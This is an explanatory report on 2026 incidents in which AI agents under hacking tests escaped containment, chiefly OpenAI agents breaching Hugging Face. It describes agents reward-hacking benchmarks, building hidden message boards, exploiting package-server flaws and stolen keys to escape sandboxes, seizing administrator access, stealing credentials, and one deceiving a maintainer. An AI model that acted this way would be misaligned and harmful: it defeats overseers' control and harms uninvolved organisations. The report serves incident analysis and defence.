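# Containment failures of AI agents with hacking tools

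## Agents, sandboxes and tests of hacking ability

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. AISI's agents had also acted against real people. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that the testers believed was closed, while AISI's used one that the testers had opened on purpose.

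### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and can work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The software that connects them, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. It runs whatever command the model's reply contains, adds the result to what the model has read so far, and requests the next reply. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time or budget. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hacking tasks. Its harness called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 375 times per task on average, over about 70 minutes.

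Between actions, the model usually writes out its reasoning, which is called its chain of thought. The harness or the system around it saves the reasoning, commands and results together as a transcript. Much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved in these cases comes from such transcripts.

### How a test runs

A cyber evaluation measures how well an agent can hack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company ran its first cyber evaluation in February 2025, using 40 capture-the-flag exercises. In this type of exercise, the tester hides a secret string, the flag, on a target system, and the agent passes by retrieving it. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's.

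Suppose a tester invents a town library. In the prompt, the tester explains that the library's catalogue runs on one machine, that a file on it holds a string called the flag, and that only the librarian's account can open the file. The tester asks the agent to retrieve the flag without attacking any other machine. The agent loads the catalogue's front page, tries the search box, and then finds the staff handbook in a public folder. The handbook contains the librarian's starting password, which nobody has changed. The agent logs in with it, opens the file and submits the flag. The scorer, the program that decides whether the agent has passed, compares the submitted flag with the one the tester planted and records a pass.

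The agent's machine and the catalogue both sit in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems, so none of this touches a real library. In the sandbox OpenAI describes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run got its own container, a walled-off space on a shared computer, with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software. Separate controls determined which networks the container could reach.

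The scorer in the library exercise checks only the string, so an agent that copied the flag from the tester's notes would also pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route the task's designers did not intend.

Testers also repeat these exercises many times. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. A run is a single session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment that logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). At that volume, something an agent does once in ten thousand runs will probably happen.

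### Why testers switch off safeguards

Commercial models come with cyber safeguards. Some are refusals that the model learned in training. Others are classifiers, separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs to block high-risk hacking work. Testers commonly switch the classifiers off, because a test with them on mostly measures the classifiers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of their tasks with the filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped the agent before its first use of a tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the agent never got past initial exploration.

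A developer who tested a model only with its classifiers on would not know what they were blocking, or how much would get through if somebody bypassed them. OpenAI gives much the same reason for testing without classifiers, saying it wants to know the most a model can do so that it can design safeguards to match. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that its tests are meant to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

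Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's own training in place. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" models, which lack safety training, but Anthropic states that the models in its three incidents were not helpful-only. OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR study the breach, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes the same about both models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal research model that did most of the hacking. Learned refusals can also persist without the classifiers, as when GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds in the unfiltered runs by Wang and colleagues.

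It is harder to judge how much of that training remained in OpenAI's case. In its first statement, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said the models ran "with reduced cyber refusals". OpenAI also redacted part of METR's account of how the company had trained and used the research model.

### Why the sandbox has doors

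Hacking requires software, and an agent in the library exercise might need a program that opens an old database format. A human doing the same exercise would download one. The people setting up the test can install everything in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

OpenAI used a package server, an internal service from which sandboxed programs could fetch software without contacting the internet directly. Wang and colleagues filtered outgoing traffic to allow only a short list of software sources. AISI gave its agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools.

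All of these leave some way out. Even a package server is a program connected to the outside, so a flaw in it can open a route to the internet. OpenAI's agents found such a flaw, a zero-day, meaning one unknown to the people who could have fixed it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to start from a sandbox that connects only to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to establish with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt an agent that leaves its scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task authorises.

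### Learned, stated and enforced limits

Three things can keep an agent within its scope: what the model has learned, the instructions in its prompt, and the limits set by the infrastructure.

A model keeps its learned limits in every harness and sandbox, but they are only tendencies, and a hacking test makes them harder to apply. The model has to attack the library's catalogue as hard as it can while leaving all other systems alone. A general reluctance to hack would spoil the test, so the model has to judge which hacking the task covers, even though it may be unsure which systems are real.

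An agent's prompt can set limits in writing. The blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes part of the ExploitGym prompt, supplied by the benchmark's creators, which requires the agent's final attack to rely on the flaw named in the task. The post argues that hacking an unrelated company plainly falls outside such a task, and that seems right. However, the quoted text defines what counts as a pass and does not list forbidden systems.

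Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, which was false. The company now advises testers to replace this description with an instruction, "You should not access the internet." An agent can follow the instruction whether or not it has a connection, but the description is useless once a web page loads.

Enforced limits are boundaries that technical controls maintain regardless of what the model decides. For example, a firewall that drops all traffic to outside addresses works equally well whether the agent is obedient or reckless, provided the firewall has no gaps. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

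In the library example, suppose that the catalogue machine has crashed, the classifiers are off and the package server has a flaw. The agent cannot reach its target. It could report the fault or give up, but it could also use the flaw to reach the internet and look for the flag there. No technical control would then keep it away from a real library's computers. The only safeguards left would be the prompt's instruction to "attack no other machine" and whatever weight the model's training gives to it. If the tester never wrote that instruction, only the training would be left. Anthropic concedes that before its incidents it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

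The softer limits do have an effect, perhaps a large one. After the breach, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which its agents used the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products instead of the sparse instructions it uses in research. It found that this could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. Some agents could still go out of bounds, however. In a hypothetical case where one agent in 20 would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or about ten in a test with 20,000 agents.

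### Agents that exceed their scope and people who misuse AI

A containment failure, in the sense that fits all these cases, is an event in which an agent affects systems or people outside its intended environment, whether or not it broke a barrier to reach them. The definition includes cases without a broken barrier because AISI correctly insists that its agents did not escape from their sandbox. They could reach people outside it without escaping, and one of them tried to deceive a real open-source maintainer.

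Such events differ from attacks in which a person picks a victim and directs an AI against it, because here nobody chose the victim. AISI also distinguishes deliberate misuse of public models from cases where capable agents go beyond their authorised scope in research or privileged-access settings. In those cases, people still set the task and built the environment, and they are responsible for both.

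The victim may be unable to tell an escaped test from an outside attack. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it assumed an outside attacker was responsible and reported it to law enforcement. In the passages Willison quotes, the company wondered whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into helping or was running a freely downloadable one. OpenAI publicly announced five days after the disclosure that its own test was the source.

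The distinction also affects which defences apply. Classifiers exist chiefly to stop customers from misusing a model. Anthropic states that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. METR did not assess the question for OpenAI's agents but thought it likely that classifiers would have stopped many of their actions. Classifiers offer no protection, however, in a test whose purpose requires them to be off.

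### The ExploitGym benchmark

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, dates from May 2026. Academics at four institutions in the United States and Germany designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, provided access to models and helped with some of the experiments. ExploitGym measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into exploits. Many flaws only crash a program, but an exploit uses a flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as running code with powers the attacker should not have.

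Earlier benchmarks that tested exploitation had at most 200 tasks. ExploitGym has 898, all of them drawn from real flaws that the software's maintainers have since repaired:

| Software under attack | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, from 161 open-source projects | 520 |
| V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers | 185 |
| The kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system | 193 |

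For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The vulnerable program runs in a separate environment, where normal use of the program does not give access to the flag. The agent must submit the right flag, and a second AI agent then reads the transcript to judge whether the exploit used the described flaw. On 58 transcripts labelled by human experts, one judging agent agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56. METR reports that OpenAI left the judging step out of its own version.

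The judging stage catches many flags that agents captured without using the assigned flaw. With common defences disabled and two hours per task, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 120 through the assigned flaw. In the other cases, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was not useful and looked for entirely new ways to attack the target. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of capability. It is also a mild form of what OpenAI's agents did two months later, though here the agents stayed inside the test environment.

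Some of the tasks cannot be solved as intended. The benchmark's creators took flaws from public records without having a working exploit for each, and their paper warns that some tasks may be impossible but doesn't say how many. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* cites a later email in which they estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable with the usual defences disabled. By that estimate, no agent could complete the other 30–40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, as intended, and that share would probably be higher with the defences on.

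OpenAI's count is lower, at 198 tasks (22%) that no model had answered correctly across many attempts. The two figures are not quite consistent, since any task that a model has properly solved must be possible. The higher figure may be an overestimate, or OpenAI, which did not use the judging stage, may have counted some flags that its agents captured through a different flaw. On either figure, a large test would give hopeless tasks to many agents, and METR found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those with such tasks.

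## OpenAI, May to early July 2026: the warnings before the breach

OpenAI's agents had been working around the limits of its research environment for about two months when the breach of Hugging Face began during a hacking test. In the first two cases OpenAI describes in detail, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet, and the other needed a file from a protein database. Both cases occurred in training runs, in which a model attempts many tasks and its scores shape its later behavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company began training several research models it did not intend to release, including the one that later did most of the hacking.

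### The package server

OpenAI ran training and tests in the same kind of container. Some containers were supposed to have no internet access. Others could access web pages through a web cache, a service that fetched them under central controls. Agents got software from the package server, which ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. The server had its own internet connection to download packages.

This arrangement made installing software more reliable, but the server's ability to fetch things from outside was also its weak point. When an agent requests a package that the server lacks, the server downloads it, keeps a copy and passes it on. The agent never connects to the internet directly, but its request makes the server contact an outside address. Only the checks on the server's side limit which addresses it can contact. An agent that finds a flaw in those checks can make the server send requests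 elsewhere and return the replies, an attack called server-side request forgery. A firewall around the container would not stop this, because the agent's traffic goes only to the package server, which the firewall allows.

Many workloads also logged in to the server with the same credential. METR points out that Artifactory does not isolate users from one another, so an agent could see what others were installing. OpenAI wanted most of its agents to work alone, but it had given them a common place to store things. If one agent could abuse the credential, so could every other agent that held it. A shared login also makes it harder to trace an action to a particular agent, which was one of the risks OpenAI had designed its controls to address.

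OpenAI had tested this sandbox and considered it sound. Since the breach, it has accepted that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that may lead outside.

### An impossible spreadsheet

On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned at length about other ways to get the files, whereas an office worker would probably have reported that the links did not work. The package server was one of the few tools the agent had, so it tried to make the server fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server.

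Other agents had done so before. The earliest such file that OpenAI can confirm dates from 20 April, almost three weeks before the spreadsheet task.

On 12 May, an agent in another training run had a similar problem with the protein file. It guessed that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and realised that it could leave a message on the package server. In its reasoning, it judged that this probably wouldn't work ("but likely no"), but it still posted a note that asked for the file by name and ended "upload if found!"

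The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents could build it with the shared credential alone, without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI's timeline describes this as a reader's credential, but it evidently let agents write to the server too.

### First contact with Hugging Face

Another agent in the protein experiment needed the same file on 13 May, and this one could use the web cache. When its searches failed, it reasoned that the task might have come from Hugging Face and looked for the file there, using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already publicly exposed.

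OpenAI's account is probably incomplete. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the company's network for ways in, but they found no sign that it had succeeded. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's.

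OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report covers the search for the file, but its timeline gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, that date is 13 days too late. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence linking the probing to the July breach.

### Internet access on 26 May

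By 26 May, agents had made the package server send requests to the internet for them, which the spreadsheet agent had failed to do. They relied partly on information from the message board. OpenAI's timeline is slightly inconsistent about where these requests could go. Its entry for 26 May refers to arbitrary outside hosts, but another entry gives 4 June as the date of the first request to an arbitrary destination.

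Also on 26 May, agents in a different workload reached the internet through the web cache. They found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used one to set up a relay, a small program that passed requests on to other sites, on Hugging Face's hosting service. Within minutes they were using the relay to search Google for a file they had tried to download from Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to the July breach either. Closing the flaw in the package server would still have left the web cache as a way out.

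### Administrator access on 26 June

Over the following month, the agents' use of the package server became more sophisticated. On 12 June, an agent got the server to contact one of the server's own internal services and return the response. By 17 June, agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second package server. Early on 26 June, they began posting explicit instructions for making the server send requests.

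That evening, agents in an ExploitGym test found a zero-day in the way the server handled credentials, which let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" one agent wrote in its chain of thought. Within about 20 minutes, agents had created two new accounts with administrator powers. Over the next week, they installed scripts that let them run commands on the server, and shared the commands, the results and more credentials on the message board.

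METR read the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain these powers. That agent had also come across the message board, and its reasoning described agents with different tasks trying to help one another. METR saw no other transcript from before 6 July, and its investigation did not cover the events of May. The public record of those events consists of OpenAI's account and traces that outsiders have found on other companies' systems.

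### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity at least three times before the breach:

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has described no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of machines on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
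| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised account and scripts on the package server, which pointed to a takeover at administrator level | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, one OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models could reach the open internet. The team had seen access that the rules did not allow. An agent reading a web page would not have been alarming in itself, because some workloads had approved access through the web cache. OpenAI has not named the team or explained whether the team passed on what it had seen.

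There may have been another warning in June. From 24 May, OpenAI's agents were also posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits there to AI agents, which used its pages to share advice on cheating and hacking. Willison notes that the activity fell to zero on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down". This is a guess, but if he is right, somebody at OpenAI knew five days before the network alert that agents were exchanging messages where they should not. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

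The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already connected the scan to a message board and to a route through the research network, and ExploitGym requires neither. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like normal test activity. OpenAI has not given the on-call staff's reasons.

The responders probably did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the package server the evening before. OpenAI mentions evidence of that only in connection with the July investigation. The company dates the first confirmed use of the agents' scripts on the server to 29 June, more than a day after the alert. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and examined the server, they might have found the new accounts before agents used the scripts.

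### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity brought the package server down. After an alert on 5 July, OpenAI opened a formal security incident and had a replacement server running less than six hours later. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator access and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

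The leaders responsible for this response treated the incident as a compromised server. They did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen an agent using the board in late May and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI has since observed that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The responders competently applied the usual remedy for an intruder's account on a server, but replacing the server did not address the larger problem that thousands of separate runs could share what they learned and some of them were looking for ways out.

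The new server started without the old messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI cleared the message board, which could suggest that responders meant to remove it. OpenAI later wrote that this was a side effect of the rebuild, which fits better with leaders not knowing about the board.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, and Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The company approved a restart on 7 July. Its researchers then began launching ExploitGym experiments, which METR says involved at least tens of thousands of agents running in parallel. The earliest runs in METR's records start at about 21:00 UTC that day, and agents were back on the public internet about three hours later.

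### Would an earlier response have prevented the breach?

OpenAI published two versions of its admission on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but changed "could" to "should" in the shorter summary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That conclusion is fair on the evidence of 27 June, when the test continued even though staff had received an alert, investigated it and found the message board.

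Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probing of Hugging Face in May could have prevented the July breach. The dates give him some support. According to Willison's timeline, drawn from an OpenAI talk, training of the "highly persistent" research model began on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team's sighting. The model had access to the package server and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there. If OpenAI had closed the message board and the route to the internet in late May, the model that later did most of the hacking would have started training without either and had less chance to learn to use them.

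An earlier warning would have helped most if it had led OpenAI to cut the package server off from the internet or keep hacking tests away from it. Fixing only the known flaw would probably have helped much less. In July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about, withdrew the shared credential and wiped the messages, but agents still got out through a different flaw within hours of the restart.

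## OpenAI and Hugging Face: how the breach unfolded

OpenAI's agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, a little over three days after getting back onto the public internet. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing units, called workers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of computers managed as one system.

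Hugging Face published a timeline of the breach in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, and OpenAI published its own in a technical report on 26 August. The two timelines agree on the main events and correct several early reports, including some of the companies' own statements.

### Out through the package server

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the agents used the package server to reach their first outside destination, the public bug tracker of an open-source project. They then began trying to fetch material about their test tasks from Hugging Face in the same way. Later that day, they set up a new message board, where they asked one another for OpenAI test exercises hosted on Hugging Face.

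On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent exploited the package server instead.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described a longer route, in which the models moved from machine to machine through the research environment until they reached one with internet access. According to the technical report, the package server itself passed on the agents' requests, and the agents spread widely through OpenAI's machines only on 19 July, after the breach was over.

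The agents also gained a base outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was running a program there that executed code sent by anyone, without requiring a login. On 9 July, agents exploited this program to gain full control of the customer's container. Hugging Face calls the container a launchpad because the agents used it to store material, run commands and send traffic throughout the attack. The agents could reach the internet from OpenAI's sandbox only through other services, but the container was already connected to it.

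Some early coverage counted Modal among the companies the agents had broken into. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face amended its post on 29 July to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The weakness was in what the customer had put on it.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, so it did not need to exploit a software flaw to get them. It confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads, then posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

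### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make a worker return some of its internal files. The worker returned them at 04:38 UTC, and the files included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour, those credentials were on the message board.

The agents first ran code at Hugging Face at 16:07, through a second flaw in the same processing system. The first flaw only revealed files, though Hugging Face's initial disclosure had described both as ways to run code, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated this. The first flaw was still serious because it gave the agents working credentials almost twelve hours before they could run any code.

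That evening, an agent installed a small program on the workers to fetch new instructions and send back results. Over the following hours, the agents took control of more workers. Another agent took over the computer that one of the workers was running on, which gave it access to more than that worker's own data.

From there the agents relied mostly on credentials and excessive permissions. The most damaging find was an account that connected several of Hugging Face's systems. A configuration error had given it administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An agent obtained the account's credential shortly before midnight. Early on 12 July, other agents created programs in two connected clusters, one of them with access to the underlying computer's files. The agents had gone from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

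Reports differ on how much access the misconfigured account gave. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, it gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a highly privileged program in another. The summary may describe what the credential allowed, while OpenAI may be describing what it could confirm its agents did.

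The agents' first thefts from the clusters included private test material. They copied a 16-megabyte archive belonging to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, into a public dataset in encrypted form. They also used a key stolen from Hugging Face to forge a credential and downloaded a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

Late on 12 July, the agents connected their launchpad to Hugging Face's private company network, using a credential they had found the day before. The network protected the company's source code from outside connections. Less than two hours later, they were downloading the code.

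Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recovered actions. They divide by day as follows:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents establish the launchpad |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents look for ways in and find 14 exposed user credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | A worker reveals production credentials; agents run code and gain wider access |
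| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents copy private test files, collect more credentials and enter the company network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download source code; Hugging Face cuts them off |

The recovered record of the agents' actions begins about two and a half days before they first ran code inside Hugging Face. Nearly 5,000 of these actions took place before the agents obtained anything from the company's production systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* got the order wrong when it reported that an agent was inside the company for about two and a half days before carrying out more than 17,600 actions.

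### What the agents took and what they left intact

The agents harmed Hugging Face's customers far less than their access would have allowed. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions. The agents also read records of search queries sent to the dataset service. They did not affect other customers' models, datasets, packages or Spaces (applications that users host on Hugging Face).

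OpenAI initially said its models had taken test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. According to later accounts, the solutions were in datasets. The agents did read an internal database belonging to the dataset service, but noze reports that they never wrote to it and that network records rule out bulk copying.

Hugging Face itself fared worse. Besides the four code repositories, the agents obtained credentials for production databases, cloud services, code hosting and the company's messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for outside services. Hugging Face's first disclosure, made before the investigation was complete, mentioned only "several credentials".

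The agents could also change Hugging Face's source code. Other people install the company's software, so a harmful change could have led to a supply-chain attack. On 13 July, agents altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which set off an automated process that contacted an outside address. The proposal was then closed and the altered branch deleted, but OpenAI's account does not specify who or what did this. None of the agents' changes reached a release. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched the versions it expected. That finding evidently covers only changes that remained in the code, since OpenAI confirms that agents made at least one temporary change.

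Most of the recovered actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that every destructive command the agent sent to its cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. Forlini quotes this as evidence that the agent was somewhat cautious. It helps explain why the agents destroyed so little despite having so much access, but they did actually copy credentials and private files.

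### The models and the number of agents

Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the breach with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early reports often described a single rogue agent. Hugging Face referred to "the agent" in its own timeline, although its first disclosure had mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Its investigators could see the attacker's actions but not the separate test runs at OpenAI that produced them.

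Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model, each drove many agents in the breach. The Washington Examiner incorrectly described the models as two agents. Agents running the internal research model carried out the main chain of the attack, from the first disclosure of files to access to the private code. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One repeated the code execution on a different worker, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to read more of the cluster's secrets. Others read limited numbers of rows from private datasets.

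OpenAI's statement of 21 July called the stronger model "pre-release", which suggested it would soon reach customers. A week later, OpenAI corrected this and said the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was a commercial model.

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

The agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. The last recovered action took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

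Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The intrusion came to light when several of these alerts were connected. According to noze's summary of the 27 July timeline, however, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them or given them enough priority. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

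The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. Outside forensic specialists joined the investigation.

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from the launchpad. It matched these against its own records and grouped the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Hugging Face used its own AI agents for the analysis and says they finished in hours what would usually take days.

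Investigators first sent the material to commercial models, but it was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests. The safeguards could not distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face did not name the models on 16 July, but its later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no outside provider could block the work and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed within the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, but does not conclude that commercial providers should drop their safeguards. A provider could instead give verified defenders more access, as OpenAI did when it added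 Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach.

### Other organisations

OpenAI found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare material, and another to store data. In the remaining two they only read information, which did not help them compromise Hugging Face. OpenAI found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests. The agents also used public web tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots, without breaking into them.

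One of the accounts, which later helped identify the attacker, belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account's credential had appeared in a public archive of leaked text. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents used the account to store stolen credentials and files for further attacks. OpenAI has found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account.

### Attacks on OpenAI's own systems

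While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others attacked the infrastructure around their tests. OpenAI treats the attacks on the test infrastructure as separate because they did not contribute to the breach.

On 9 July, an agent began attempting a supply-chain attack inside OpenAI. It succeeded in replacing a trusted piece of benchmark software in the package server's storage with a version it controlled. If its target machine had loaded the replacement, the agent could have run commands there and completed its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement.

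Agents took over the package server on 13 July, a week after OpenAI rebuilt it. They used the Organization 1 account to supply a malicious software package, exploited another zero-day and stole the key the server uses to sign credentials. With that key, they could issue themselves an administrator's credential.

OpenAI did not detect this takeover at the time. On 19 July, agents running a third model, also unreleased, found the stolen key, along with instructions for using it, in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the network could read. They used what earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. The third model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different later training.

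The agents went further that day than they had in June or early July. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of the computer running the package server. They then gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

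The independent investigation did not cover these events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of 19 July comes from OpenAI itself.

### How OpenAI discovered its role

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the first disclosure, to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI had not connected the attack with its own tests, which were still running.

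At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts connected with the package server. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym test, but at first saw no relation to Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the underlying computer and created another administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent captured a flag by developing a working exploit, as the test intended.

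On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), an account of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

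Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 storage account. The two matching credentials alone might have been a coincidence, because more than one party can obtain leaked credentials, but together with these findings they made the link hard to dispute. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably involved and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

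Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week. That fits the seven days between 13 and 20 July. OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which gives the company too much credit. OpenAI's tool detected an attack on the company's own systems six days after the breach had ended, and the company needed Hugging Face's findings to connect that attack to the breach.

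### Shutting down the tests and the model

OpenAI first had to remove the agents from its own infrastructure. In the early hours of 20 July, responders stopped six programs that agents had started in the cluster and disabled 311 repositories that were part of the message board. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

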